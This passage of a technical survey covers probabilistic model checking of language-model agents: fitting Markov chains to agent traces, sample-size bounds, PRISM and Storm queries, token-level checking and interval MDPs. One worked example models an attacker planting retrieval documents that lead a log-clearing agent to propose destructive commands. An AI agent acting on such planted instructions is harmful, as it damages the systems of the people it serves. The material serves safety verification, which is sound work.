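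TraceToChain estimates each transition probability as (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + m + 2), where m is the number of groups. This gives every transition to a state or to either ending a nonzero probability, even if the code doesn't allow it. In a chain with five groups, a state with 50 recorded visits and no recorded failures still gets a 1/57 (1.8%) chance of immediate failure. The added probability matters little for an agent that fails a third of its tasks, but it would obscure a danger that occurs once in 351 tasks.

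The pipeline also gives an interval for every entry, using both the Dirichlet posterior and the bootstrap, which refits the chain to random resamples of the runs. In one example, the estimated probability of moving from the "wait" state to success was 0.057, with an interval from 0.007 to 0.153.

#### Success within a number of steps

The fitted chain gives the probability R(d) that the agent succeeds within d steps:

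R(d) = e (I − Q^d) (I − Q)^(−1) R

Q is the matrix of probabilities of moving between unfinished states, and I is the identity matrix. The R on the right is the column of probabilities of moving from each unfinished state straight to success, and e is a row with 1 for the starting state and 0 elsewhere. eQ^t gives the probability of being in each unfinished state after t steps, so eQ^tR is the probability of succeeding at step t + 1. These terms form a geometric series, and the formula is their sum from t = 0 to d − 1.

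For the log-clearing agent, Q and R are the single numbers 0.298 and 0.70. The probability of success within three rounds is therefore 0.70 × (1 − 0.298³) / 0.702, or 97.1%.

The entries of (I − Q)^(−1) are the average numbers of visits to each state before the run ends. For example, suppose an agent moves from planning to a tool call with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails. The tool call leads to success half the time and back to planning half the time. Starting from planning, the agent makes 1.64 tool calls on average, and half of them lead to success, so the agent succeeds in 82% of runs.

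#### Two tests of the fit

TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes two tests. One is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which compares the cumulative curve of step counts for successful runs in the log with the curve the chain predicts. The test rejects the chain if the largest gap between the curves is too big to be plausibly due to chance.

The other test checks for longer memory. It fits a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two states instead of one, and compares the two chains using the Akaike information criterion (AIC). This measure balances better fit against extra parameters:

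Δ = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁)

ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-likelihoods of the first-order and second-order chains, which measure how well each fits the log, and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of free parameters. If Δ is negative, the test rejects the first-order chain.

The researchers tried the tests on synthetic traces. Together, the tests accepted all 30 sets from a first-order chain. The AIC test rejected all 15 sets from a second-order chain, but the KS test rejected none of them.

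The KS test can miss the problem, as it does for the booking agent. When the chain has a single calendar state, all successful runs take the same number of steps in the log and in the chain, so the timing fits perfectly. The AIC test detects the error because the user's answer, the state just before the calendar check, determines whether the agent books.

But the AIC test would miss the same error if the agent also looked up the price between the calendar check and the booking. The last two states would then be "calendar" and "price" whether the user had said yes or no, so a second-order chain would predict the booking no better than a first-order one. The first-order chain would pass both tests and still give a probability of one quarter that a run ends in a forbidden booking.

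The AIC test can also miss hidden dependences that affect only rare, dangerous events. With five groups, a second-order chain has about 120 more free parameters, so it must raise the log-likelihood by more than 120 before the test rejects the simpler chain. A dependence that affects only an event seen three times in the log won't raise it that much.

#### The held-out experiment

In the main experiment, the researchers generated 400 runs for each of seven agent frameworks, fitted a chain to 200 of them and tested it on the other 200. For every d up to 50, they compared the predicted R(d) with the share of test runs that had succeeded within d steps. Each framework's largest gap was at most 0.053, and the median of these seven gaps was 0.048. With 200 test runs, chance alone can produce gaps of about this size, so the fit was about as good as a test of this size can show.

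The frameworks are named after real agent designs, such as ReAct and AutoGPT, but the researchers generated the runs from Markov chains rather than from these agents. The chains' structure imitates a published classification of agent failures. The researchers then added noise to the features and cut about 5% of the runs short. The experiment therefore shows that the pipeline can recover a Markov chain from noisy traces when such a chain produced them. It is still unknown whether real agents' steps fall into such clear groups and how often the two tests would reject real logs. The researchers leave raw traces from SWE-bench and tau-bench to future work because these first need stable definitions of the step features.

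An error of 0.05 is also large for questions about safety. It may be acceptable when estimating a success rate of 70%, but it is nearly twenty times the log-clearing agent's probability of harm.

### How many runs are enough

Under a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, an estimate's error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the sampled data. For learned chains, the guarantee covers only the error from limited sampling. Wang and Wei note that it doesn't cover error from a bad state abstraction.

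The cheapest guarantee is for a single question about how runs end, such as whether the agent causes harm before it finishes. Bazille and colleagues show that n runs are enough if

n ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/δ) [1/4 − (|1/2 − p| − 2ε/3)²]

where p is the observed share of runs that end in harm. Measuring a harm rate of 0.28% to within 0.1 percentage points, with 99% confidence, takes about 37,000 runs. The developer doesn't need to know which transitions are possible, but every run must eventually end (with probability 1). A step limit in the scaffold ensures this.

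Plain frequencies are sufficient here, because a chain fitted by frequencies to complete runs reproduces exactly the observed share of harmful runs. Every visit to a state either starts a run or follows a recorded transition, so the average number of visits to each state is the same in the fitted chain as in the log. Multiplying each state's average visits by its recorded frequency of moving to "harm", and summing over the states, gives the observed share of harmful runs. This result depends only on the counts, so it holds even if the agent's behaviour depends on its earlier history.

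For this question, the chain therefore adds nothing to counting harmful runs, and both methods give zero if the log contains none. The result also makes the TraceToChain experiment less impressive, because any fitted chain would match the final success rate of the runs used to fit it, apart from the effects of smoothing and of runs cut short, whether or not the Markov assumption held. The shape of the curve before it levels off is the informative part of the comparison.

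A chain is useful for questions that we can't answer directly from the log, such as what effect a better guard would have, but its individual rows have to be accurate. The sample rule that Wang and Wei use for agents applies the same formula to each state, with n as the number of visits to the state and p as an estimated transition probability. It also divides δ by the number of states, so that the chance of badly estimating even one row stays below δ.

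For example, take a model with 10 states, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. A state with two outcomes, with estimated probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, then needs about 1,088 recorded visits:

(2/0.05²) × ln(2/0.001) × [0.25 − (0.3 − 0.033)²] ≈ 800 × 7.60 × 0.179 ≈ 1,088

If a state has more than two outcomes, p should be the probability closest to one half, because that one needs the most data. The theorem by Bazille and colleagues takes the largest requirement in the row for this reason. The formula printed in *PROBGUARD* uses the probability furthest from one half. For a row with probabilities 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, the printed formula gives about 310 visits, but the correct figure is about 1,350.

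Developers also need a valid rule for when to stop collecting data. An ordinary confidence interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, so the stated confidence no longer holds if a developer keeps adding runs and recomputing the interval until it looks narrow enough. Kueffner and colleagues found this mistake in most earlier work on learning MDPs from samples. They correct it by using confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid however often one looks at the data.

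### Small errors in a row, large errors in the answer

Even when the rows are estimated accurately, the computed probability of harm can be far off. Suppose an agent stays in its working state with probability 0.98 at each step, succeeds with probability 0.01 and causes harm with probability 0.01. The two endings are equally likely, so the probability of eventual harm is 0.5. Now suppose the estimates are 0.015 for success and 0.005 for harm. Each is off by 0.005, well within the required ε = 0.05 for each entry, but the computed probability of eventual harm is 0.005/0.02, or 0.25.

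The error grows because the agent spends 50 steps on average in the working state, and the same small error applies at every step. The answer depends on the ratio of the two exit probabilities, and an error of 0.005 is half of an exit probability of 0.01. If the agent always finished in one step, with probability 0.5 for each ending, the same error would only change the answer from 0.5 to 0.495.

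This example is a special case of one by Bazille and colleagues, who show that the error in the answer can come arbitrarily close to 0.5 however small the errors in the rows are. They also prove an upper limit for any given chain. If the absolute errors in each row add up to at most η, then

error in the answer < ℓη / Cond

Cond depends on the unfinished states from which the agent could still reach the target, here "harm". It is the smallest probability, across these states, that the agent leaves the group within ℓ steps, either by reaching the target or by losing any chance of reaching it. In the example, the group contains only the working state, which the agent leaves with probability 0.02 in one step. The errors in the row add up to 0.01, so the limit on the error is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, twice the actual error of 0.25.

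The limit holds only if the learned chain and the real one have the same possible transitions. The developer can calculate Cond from the learned chain because the proof also holds with the two chains swapped.

#### A guarantee for many questions at once

Bazille and colleagues use this limit to bound the error in the estimated probability of every property in computation tree logic (CTL), a relative of PCTL without probability thresholds. One such property is "harm is eventually reached". For the guarantee to hold, the developer must know which transitions are possible and smooth their estimated probabilities, with a constant small enough that smoothing adds at most a tenth to the statistical error.

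The number of visits needed from each state also grows by a factor of (1.1·B)², where B is the largest value of ℓ/Cond over all possible targets. The log-clearing agent leaves its working state with probability 0.702 in every round, so B is about 1.4 and the factor is about 2.5. For the agent that stays in the same state with probability 0.98, B is 50 and the factor is 3,025. If the ten-state model above contained such a loop, the number of visits needed would rise from 1,088 to 3.3 million.

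In their experiments, the researchers compared the cost of learning a chain for one failure property with the cost of learning it for all of CTL, at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05:

| System | Recorded steps for one property | Recorded steps for all of CTL |
|---|---|---|
| 3 states, 4 transitions | 191 | 1,463 |
| 30 states, all connected | 2,753 | 8,404 |
| 64 states, nine components that fail and get repaired | 1,386 | 1,872,863 |
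| 200 states, all connected | 18,335 | 79,823 |

The 64-state system needs so many runs because all nine components almost never fail together. The learner can conclude that such a failure is very unlikely without observing one, but it must observe many to answer any question about what happens afterwards. A scaffold with a rarely used emergency procedure would have the same problem.

The guarantee can't cover every property. In linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes single runs in detail, there is always some formula whose probability is wrong by more than ε, however small the error in the chain. Bazille and colleagues also exclude PCTL, because a tiny error can move a probability across a threshold and make a true formula false. A developer can still check the requirement P≤0.01 [ F harm ] by leaving a margin. If the guaranteed error is at most 0.002 and the chain gives 0.003, the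 requirement holds with the stated confidence, but a result of 0.009 would be inconclusive because the true probability could exceed 0.01.

Wang and Wei measured B on chains learned from real runs. For a language-model agent doing household tasks in a simulator, B ranged from 1 to 481, and the CTL guarantee would have needed between 530 and about 100,000 traces. For a simulated self-driving car, which stayed in the same state more than 99.9% of the time, B was between 10 million and 100 million. They therefore used plain frequencies for the car and settled for a guarantee on one property. That guarantee needs between 185 and 1,016 traces, but they learned each chain in the experiments from only 30.

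## Computing exact answers with PRISM and Storm

Once a developer has chosen the states and estimated the probabilities, a model checker can compute how likely the agent is to reach any of those states. The answers are exact in that they cover every possible run of the model instead of a sample. But they are only as accurate as the model, and most methods compute them to a limited number of digits.

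### Searching the graph and solving the equations

Give every state s an unknown x_s, the probability of ever reaching "harm" from s. In the harm state itself this is 1. From any other state, the run moves to a next state s′ and continues from there, so

x_s = sum of P(s, s′) · x_s′ over all next states s′

In matrix form this is x = Px. The equation for H in the log-clearing example is the case where s is "working".

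These equations can have more than one solution. The "done" state leads only back to itself, so its equation is x = x, which any number satisfies. A solver that returned 1 would report that every finished task ends in harm.

The checker therefore starts with the graph of possible transitions, ignoring the sizes of their probabilities. It searches backwards from "harm", and any state it doesn't reach has probability 0. It then searches backwards from the zero states without passing through "harm". Any state this second search doesn't reach has probability 1, because in a finite chain, a run that always has some chance of reaching the target eventually reaches it. In the example, "done" gets 0 and "harm" gets 1, so only "working" is left to solve for.

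Some questions need no arithmetic. For example, the agent that keeps checking on a backup can only wait or succeed, so the graph search alone shows that it eventually succeeds with probability 1, as long as the model includes the transition to success.

### Value iteration

A checker can solve for the remaining states by elimination, as in the hand calculation, but for large models it usually iterates. Value iteration sets every remaining unknown to 0 and then repeatedly substitutes the current values into the right-hand side of the equations. For the log-clearing agent with unlimited retries, each pass replaces x with 0.002 + 0.298x:

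0.002, 0.002596, 0.002774, 0.002827, 0.002842, …

The sequence climbs towards 0.002849, the value of H. The nth number is also the probability of harm within n rounds, so the third one answers the question for a scaffold that stops after three. Running the three-round PRISM program from earlier with three queries gives the complete picture:

| Query | Result |
|---|---|
| `P=? [ F "done" ]` | 97.1% |
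| `P=? [ F "harm" ]` | 0.28% |
| `P=? [ F "stopped" ]` | 2.6% |

#### Stopping too early

Without a round limit, the sequence of values approaches the exact answer but never reaches it, so the program needs a rule for when to stop. The obvious rule is to stop once a pass changes the values by less than some threshold, though a small change doesn't guarantee a small error. In a loop that repeats with probability r, the remaining error is r/(1−r) times the last change. For the log-clearing agent, r is 0.298, so the error is less than half the last change and the rule works well.

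Value iteration can be badly wrong if it stops once the change between iterations falls below a threshold. Suppose an agent stays in its working state with probability 0.98 at each step and otherwise succeeds or causes harm with equal probability. With a threshold of 0.01, the first two estimates of the probability of harm are 0.01 and 0.0198. They differ by 0.0098, so the program stops and reports about 2%, although the correct answer is 50%.

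By default, PRISM stops iterating when the change relative to the current value falls below 10⁻⁶. A relative rule is better here, but with a threshold of 1% value iteration would still stop at 0.34. A stricter threshold reduces the error for this agent, but with any fixed threshold, iteration can still stop too early if a loop repeats often enough. PRISM also reports an error if the computation has not converged after 10,000 passes, which catches some of the slow cases. In Storm, Volk and colleagues loosened the precision from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1 and got a winning probability of 0.58 for the Orchard game instead of 0.63.

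The cure is to approach the answer from both sides. Interval iteration runs a second sequence that starts at 1 and comes down. For the log-clearing agent the two sequences are:

| Pass | From below | From above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002000 | 0.300000 |
| 2 | 0.002596 | 0.091400 |
| 3 | 0.002774 | 0.029237 |
| 6 | 0.002847 | 0.003547 |
| 12 | 0.002849 | 0.002849 |

The true value always lies between the lower and upper values, apart from rounding error, so the program can safely stop when the gap is small enough. For the agent with the 0.98 loop and a threshold of 0.01, this takes 228 passes and gives a range from 0.495 to 0.505. The graph search has to come first, because otherwise the upper value for "done" would stay at 1.

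PRISM users have to turn on interval iteration. Storm offers optimistic value iteration, which guesses an upper bound from the lower bounds and then verifies the guess. On the Orchard game, it took Volk and colleagues 0.018 seconds, compared with 0.015 for ordinary value iteration, so the extra safety added only 0.003 seconds. For small models, PRISM can also calculate with exact fractions, which gives 1/351 as the probability of harm.

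### Leaving a choice open

Suppose the log-clearing agent now retrieves a maintenance document before each command. An ordinary document leaves the probabilities as they were. But an attacker may have planted a document with instructions to delete things, and after reading one of these the agent proposes a correct command with probability a = 0.5, a harmless wrong one with b = 0.3 and a destructive one with c = 0.2. Nobody knows how often the agent will meet planted documents, so the model leaves the choice open:

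```
mdp

const double g = 0.90;  // guard blocks a destructive command

module agent
  s : [0..2] init 0;    // 0 working, 1 done, 2 harm

  [ordinary] s=0 -> 0.70:(s'=1) + 0.02*(1-g):(s'=2) + (0.28+0.02*g):(s'=0);
  [planted]  s=0 -> 0.50:(s'=1) + 0.20*(1-g):(s'=2) + (0.30+0.20*g):(s'=0);
  [] s=1 | s=2 -> true;
endmodule

label "harm" = s=2;
```

With a planted document, a round ends in harm with probability 0.02 and in a retry with probability 0.48. To find the highest probability of harm, the checker takes the worse of the two documents in every pass:

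x = max(0.002 + 0.298x, 0.02 + 0.48x)

The values are now 0.02, 0.0296, 0.0342 and so on, up to 0.0385. Replacing "max" with "min" gives 0.0028 again, so the query `Pmin=? [ F "harm" ]` returns 0.28% and `Pmax=? [ F "harm" ]` returns 3.8%. The requirement P≤0.01 [ F harm ], which held before, now fails.

This range differs from a confidence interval because the model has no information about which of its values are more likely. If planted documents turned up at random in 1% of rounds, the probability of harm would be 0.31%, close to the bottom of the range. If the attacker could plant only one document, the maximum would be 2.1%, reached when that document appears in the first round. A developer can express that limit by adding a variable that records whether the attacker has already used the document.

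The checker can also return the policy that produces the extreme value. For the maximum, that policy is "planted every time". For reachability without a step limit, a policy that depends only on the current state can always achieve the extreme value. With a step or cost limit, the worst policy may also depend on how much of that limit remains.

Policy iteration is an alternative to value iteration for solving such a model. It starts with some policy, solves the resulting Markov chain and then checks whether a different choice would make the answer worse. Starting from "always ordinary", it computes 0.28%, finds that a single planted document would raise this to 2.1%, switches to "always planted" and computes 3.8%. No further change raises the value, so it stops. Volk and colleagues also show how to solve the problem with a linear-programming solver, which here finds the smallest x that satisfies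 both x ≥ 0.002 + 0.298x and x ≥ 0.02 + 0.48x.

Open choices complicate iteration from both sides. If the agent may also wait indefinitely in the working state, that state gains the option x = x, and because the checker takes the maximum over the options, the upper sequence stays at 1. To avoid this, the checker has to find the loops in which a policy could remain forever and merge each into a single state before iterating.

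### Calls, tokens and money

Developers also want to know what a run costs. Both checkers let them attach a number to each state or transition, which the literature calls a reward even when it is a cost. The checker then computes the expected total. In the log-clearing agent, suppose the first prompt and reply take 2,000 tokens, and each later round takes 1,000 more than the one before because the prompt contains the failed attempts. In the three-round program this is:

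```
rewards "tokens"
  s=0 : 2000 + 1000*(r-1);
endrewards
```

The query `R{"tokens"}=? [ F "done" | "harm" | "stopped" ]` gives the expected number of tokens until the run ends. Every run has a first round, 29.8% have a second and 8.9% have a third, so the answer is 2,000 + 0.298 × 3,000 + 0.0888 × 4,000, or about 3,250 tokens.

The target of an expected-token query must include every way a run can end. If the target is only "done", the query returns infinity, because 2.9% of runs never reach it. PRISM defines the expected number of tokens used before reaching a target as infinite whenever the probability of reaching it is below 1, even if no run uses more than 9,000 tokens.

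An average can also hide the runs that use the most tokens. One run in eleven goes to a third round and uses 9,000 tokens, nearly three times the mean. If the limit is 5,000 tokens, the developer needs the probability of finishing within it, which is 90.9%. Storm can answer cost-bounded queries like this directly, without the developer having to add a token counter to the model by hand.

For an MDP, the expected cost has a minimum and a maximum, like a probability. In the model with retrieved documents and no round limit, the agent makes 1.42 calls on average if every document is ordinary and 1.92 if every document is planted, so an attack makes the agent more expensive to run as well as more dangerous.

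Both programs can also combine several goals in one query. For the version of the agent that may retry or hand over to a person, a developer could ask for the lowest probability of harm among policies that finish at least 90% of tasks. The answer is 0.26%, compared with 0.2% for always handing over and 0.28% for always retrying.

### What the two programs offer

PRISM was first released in 2001, and version 4.10 came out in January 2026. It has both a graphical interface and a command line. Storm is about ten years old and is designed for speed and for use from Python, where a developer can build a model, check it, extract a policy and check again in one script. This suits a team whose agent logs and estimation code are already in Python.

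| | PRISM | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to write a model | PRISM language, or files listing the transitions | PRISM language, the exchange format JANI, or Python |
| Model types | Markov chains, MDPs, partially observable MDPs, continuous-time chains, timed automata | Markov chains, MDPs, partially observable MDPs, continuous-time models |
| Questions | Probabilities, expected costs, several goals at once, long-run averages | Probabilities, expected costs, several goals at once, cost-bounded and conditional probabilities |
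| Help with large models | Four engines, from plain tables to decision diagrams | Decision diagrams, merging of equivalent states |

Both also accept interval models, and both can treat probabilities as unknown parameters.

Continuous-time models describe how long things take, which is useful if a scaffold has timeouts. Partially observable MDPs are useful when whoever makes the choices can't see the whole state. In an ordinary MDP, the worst-case policy may use any fact in the state, so a modeled attacker could wait until a backup has failed, even if no real attacker could know that it had. Limiting what the policy can see gives a less pessimistic answer, but no algorithm can solve the resulting problem in general, so the tools compute bounds. Volk and colleagues tried this on a version of Orchard in which someone secretly removes fruit before the game. The best winning probability was 66.6%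 for players who could see the trees and 66.0% for players who could not.

#### Where the states run out

Each new variable multiplies the maximum number of states by the number of values it can take. A scaffold with 50 steps, 100 units of token budget and 12 yes/no facts about its workspace can have up to 50 × 100 × 2¹², or about 20 million, states. PRISM's default engine stores two to four 8-byte numbers for each state, and according to the manual an ordinary PC can handle between 10 million and 100 million states. Six more yes/no facts would raise this model's maximum to about 1.3 billion.

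Often only a small fraction of these combinations can occur, and PRISM's explicit engine builds only the states that a run can reach. Other methods exploit regularity. A decision diagram stores a table as a graph with shared parts, which lets Storm represent the Orchard game's nearly 45,000 transitions with 946 nodes. Bisimulation merges states that have the same labels and the same probabilities of moving to each merged group, and it shrinks Orchard by 95%. In the three-round program for the log-clearing agent, bisimulation would merge the duplicate endings automatically.

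But decision diagrams and bisimulation may help less with models learned from logs than with board games. Decision diagrams often perform poorly when a model contains many different probabilities, and probabilities estimated from counts nearly all differ. Two states with the same true behaviour might get estimates of 0.291 and 0.304, and exact bisimulation would then not merge them. The developer can round the estimates or give similar states a shared row, but either change adds error to the model.

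### Querying the language model during the check

Everything so far has relied on estimated probabilities for the language model's replies. A few studies avoid the estimates by calling the language model while building the chain.

#### The model as a policy

In the study with the slippery ice, Gross and colleagues started from tasks already fully described as MDPs in the PRISM language. One function turned each state into a prompt, and another extracted an action from the reply or could fall back on a default if the reply contained no valid action. Their program began at the starting state, asked for an action, added every state that action could lead to, and repeated this for each new state until no more appeared. Storm then checked the finished chain.

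They tested five small open models, with about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on three tasks. For comparison, they trained a policy for each task by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with rewards.

| Task and bad outcome | Probability under the language models | States in their chains | Probability under the trained policy | States in its chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy grid: falls into the water | 0.96 to 0.98 for four models, 0 for one | 4 to 17 | 0.18 | 14 |
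| Taxi: runs out of fuel | 1 for three models, 0 for two | 6 to 11 | 0 | 252 |
| Stock trading: goes bankrupt | 0.15 for one model, 0 for three, no result for one | 48 to 691 | 0 | 130 |

The chains contain more information than the probabilities. In the taxi task, each language model's chain has as many transitions as states, so every state has exactly one successor and the taxi always drives the same route. The trained policy's chain has 252 states. A bankruptcy score of 0 doesn't necessarily indicate good trading, since a trader who never buys anything can't go bankrupt.

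Calling the language model took most of the time. The one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, needed more than four hours for the 17 states of the icy grid and hit the five-hour limit on the trading task.

The poor scores are out of date. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gave two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, the PRISM code of similar tasks and had them write all the weights of a small neural network that chooses the actions. Storm checked each network. All 18 networks achieved the best probability that any policy can reach: 0.822 for crossing the ice and 1 for completing two taxi jobs or reaching a trading target. The comparison with the earlier study isn't direct, because the newer models are far larger and were given the full rules. The design also removes the speed problem. The language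 model writes the network in a few calls, and the checker then queries the network instead of the language model, so Storm could handle MDPs with thousands of states.

Checking was still necessary. Two of the six taxi networks that Gross obtained for two jobs had probability 0 of completing a third. In another experiment, the taxi had to finish both jobs without carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1. The language model then edited the network to match a list of optimal actions. This raised agreement from 37.9% to 98.4% of states but reduced the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. After Storm reported the failure, one more edit brought the probability back to 1. Average agreement over states is a poor predictor of whether a run succeeds, because one wrong action in a state that every run visits can make every run fail.

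Exact answers can also be used to grade a language model's answers. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) does this for questions about seven MDPs, such as which action is best in a given state.

#### The chain of tokens

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies the method to the text itself. In its tool, LLMChecker, each state is a piece of text, and each transition adds one token. The transition probabilities are the language model's next-token probabilities, so they don't have to be estimated from logs.

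A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so at each step the tool keeps only the most likely ones, stopping when their probabilities add up to a threshold α or when it has kept k tokens. The remaining probability goes to a separate end state. After L tokens the text ends, and an ordinary program scores it, for example by counting male and female words. Storm then computes the probability of a given score.

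| Opening text | Property | Tokens added | Model | States | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The player won because" | Leans male | 5 | Mistral-7B | 255,085 | 0.0365 |
| | | | Llama-2-7b | 188,108 | 0.0003 |
| "Lolita, light of my life," | Close to the novel's text | 5 | Gemma-7B | 1,823 | 0.33 |
| | | | Gemma-2B | 1,843 | 0.06 |
| "The exam was" | Positive in tone | 4 | Gemma-7B | 185 | 0.10 |
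| | | | Llama-2-7b | 690 | 0.01 |

Checking Mistral-7B took more than 13 hours for five tokens. The results also hold only for the exact opening text. Replacing "player" with "athlete" or "contestant" noticeably changed the probability of male words.

The figure of 0.0365 for Mistral-7B is a lower bound because it leaves out the pruned texts. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* that the kept texts carry at least α^L of the total probability, provided the limit of k tokens never takes effect. For the sentence about the player, α was 0.8 and L was 5, so the kept texts are guaranteed to carry only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the probability. Up to 67% could have gone to texts that the tool never examined, so the true value could be as high as 0.71, or higher if the limit of k tokens took effect.

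A larger k doesn't always change the answer much. With two added tokens and α = 0.9, the answer for Gemma-2B was 0.004 with k = 9 (499 states) and 0.005 with k = 32,000 (9,637 states).

Because text only gets longer, this chain is a tree, and the probability of a bad ending is the sum of the probabilities of the bad leaves. Kapoor and colleagues therefore replaced Storm with their own code, which processes all texts of the same length together on a graphics card. They found that four models refused every harmful request when they always chose the most likely token, but still differed a hundredfold in the probability of harmful continuations, which testing one reply per prompt would not reveal.

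#### Why this does not reach a working agent

Neither approach needs estimated transition frequencies, because all the probabilities are already known. The game's rules set the chance of slipping on the ice, and the token probabilities come from the language model. For an agent on a company server, the developer still has to estimate how often commands fail or searches return misleading pages.

The agent's memory is a bigger obstacle. In the ice task, the prompt contains only the current square, so 17 states need at most 17 prompts. But an agent's prompt usually contains its whole history. If each of 20 rounds can turn out in three ways, there are 3²⁰ possible histories, or about 3.5 billion, each with its own prompt. At one second per call, making one call for each history would take about 110 years. A developer could replace the history in the prompt with a short summary, but the check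 would then apply only to an agent that works from that summary.

Token trees grow even faster. They can have k^L leaves, and the guaranteed minimum probability they cover shrinks with every token. At α = 0.99, the tree for a 1,000-token reply could cover as little as 0.004% of the probability. An agent may write hundreds of such replies in one run.

Fixing the random seed also changes what the model checker verifies. Gross and colleagues fixed it to get a single action for each state, because their software didn't give them the token probabilities. Their result describes one fixed policy, whereas a deployed agent may choose a different action each time it reaches the same state, even at temperature zero.

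Token probabilities may still be useful inside a larger model of an agent. If a scaffold asks for a one-word decision, such as "approve" or "reject", the language model's token probabilities give the exact transition probabilities for that prompt, including those of outcomes too rare to appear in a log. But a state in the finite model usually stands for many prompts, so the developer would have to average over the prompts that occur in practice and would need recorded runs to estimate how often each one occurs.

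## Interval models: carrying the estimation error into the answer

A model checker that receives c = 0.02 computes with exactly 0.02, whether the estimate comes from 50 model calls or 50,000. An interval model accounts for this difference in precision. The developer supplies lower and upper bounds for each transition probability, and the checker computes lower and upper bounds for the answer.

### From counts to intervals

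Suppose the developer of the log-clearing agent has a log of 1,000 proposed commands, of which 700 were correct, 280 harmless but wrong, and 20 destructive. The developer also tested the guard on 100 destructive commands, and it blocked 90. These frequencies match the values used so far, so the point estimate of eventual harm is still 0.28%.

A Clopper–Pearson interval contains the values of the true probability that are compatible with the count. For destructive commands, the 95% interval runs from 0.0123 to 0.0307. If c were 0.0123, only 2.5% of such logs would contain 20 or more destructive commands, and if c were 0.0307, only 2.5% would contain 20 or fewer. For k occurrences in n trials and an error rate α, the two ends are quantiles of Beta distributions:

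lower = Beta⁻¹(α/2; k, n − k + 1)

upper = Beta⁻¹(1 − α/2; k + 1, n − k)

If the event never occurred, the lower end is 0.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler interval, the observed frequency plus or minus √(ln(2/α) / 2n). Its width depends only on the number of trials, which makes it far too wide for rare events:

| Quantity | Count | 95% Clopper–Pearson | 95% Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, correct command | 700 of 1,000 | 0.671 to 0.728 | 0.657 to 0.743 |
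| b, harmless wrong command | 280 of 1,000 | 0.252 to 0.309 | 0.237 to 0.323 |
| c, destructive command | 20 of 1,000 | 0.0123 to 0.0307 | 0 to 0.063 |
| g, guard blocks | 90 of 100 | 0.824 to 0.951 | 0.764 to 1 |

The Hoeffding interval for c includes 0, although the log contains 20 destructive commands.

A developer can also bound the error of a whole row at once. The L1 distance between two rows is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. According to the Weissman bound, the L1 distance between the estimated and the true row is, with probability at least 1 − α, no more than

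√(2 ln((2^m − 2)/α) / n)

where m is the number of possible outcomes. Take a row with ten outcomes, each with an estimated probability of 0.1, and 1,000 visits. At 95% confidence the distance is at most 0.14, so at most 0.07 of the probability can be on the wrong outcomes. Hoeffding intervals with the same joint confidence let each entry move by 0.055. Five entries could then rise while the other five fall, which puts 0.27 in the wrong place. The L1 bound is therefore better when the danger is spread over many outcomes, and separate intervals are better when one outcome matters most. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey of the field, list tool support for L1 models as future work.

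### Many intervals, one claim

A 95% interval misses the true value in up to 5% of samples, and a model contains many intervals. If a model has 30 of them and their errors are independent, all 30 contain their true values only about 21% of the time. A bound on the answer is guaranteed to hold only when they all do, so its confidence can be much lower than 95%.

The usual correction is the union bound. The chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of their individual error rates, whether or not the errors are independent. To be 95% sure that all 30 intervals are correct, the developer divides the allowed 5% error rate by 30 and computes each interval at an error rate of 0.17%. With 1,000 visits to each state, this increases the Hoeffding half-width only from 0.043 to 0.060.

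The formulas for the intervals also assume independent trials, which model calls within one run may not be.

### The interval MDP and its adversary

An interval MDP is like an ordinary MDP, except that each transition has a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability. It represents every MDP whose probabilities lie within the bounds and add up to 1 in each row. Such an MDP exists exactly when, in each row, the lower bounds add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1 (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026, *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*).

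To find the extreme answers in this infinite family, the theory adds an imaginary adversary called nature. Each time the policy takes an action, nature picks any distribution within the bounds for that state and action, and the next state is drawn from it. Nature's choice in one row doesn't restrict its choice in another, which makes the problem tractable because the checker can handle one row at a time. Without this independence, Suilen and colleagues note, even evaluating a given policy is NP-hard in general. But if several rows depend on the same unknown, nature may give it a different value in each, which makes the range wider than necessary. Parametric models avoid this problem.

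In the log-clearing agent, c and g come from separate measurements, so it helps to give the guard's check its own state. In PRISM, the developer writes an interval where a probability would normally go:

```
// 0 working, 1 guard check, 2 done, 3 harm
[] s=0 -> [0.671,0.728]:(s'=2) + [0.252,0.309]:(s'=0)
          + [0.0123,0.0307]:(s'=1);
[] s=1 -> [0.824,0.951]:(s'=0) + [0.049,0.176]:(s'=3);
```

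If the model also contains nondeterministic choices, a query has to specify two things: whether the policy makes harm more or less likely, and whether nature does. For the version of the agent that may retry or hand over to a person after a failed round, there are four answers:

| | Nature minimises harm | Nature maximises harm |
|---|---|---|
| Policy minimises harm (always hand over) | 0.06% | 0.54% |
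| Policy maximises harm (always retry) | 0.08% | 0.80% |

In a safety claim, a developer who doesn't control the policy needs to use 0.80%, while one who can program the scaffold to hand over every time can use 0.54%. The left column can't support a safety claim because it assumes that every estimation error was in the agent's favour.

#### Picking once or at every visit

An interval model can either keep one distribution per row for the whole run or allow a new one at each visit, always within the intervals. Keeping one fits estimation error, since c has a single true value that the log doesn't determine. Allowing a new one at each visit also covers a probability that drifts within its bounds. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025) assume this version in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*.

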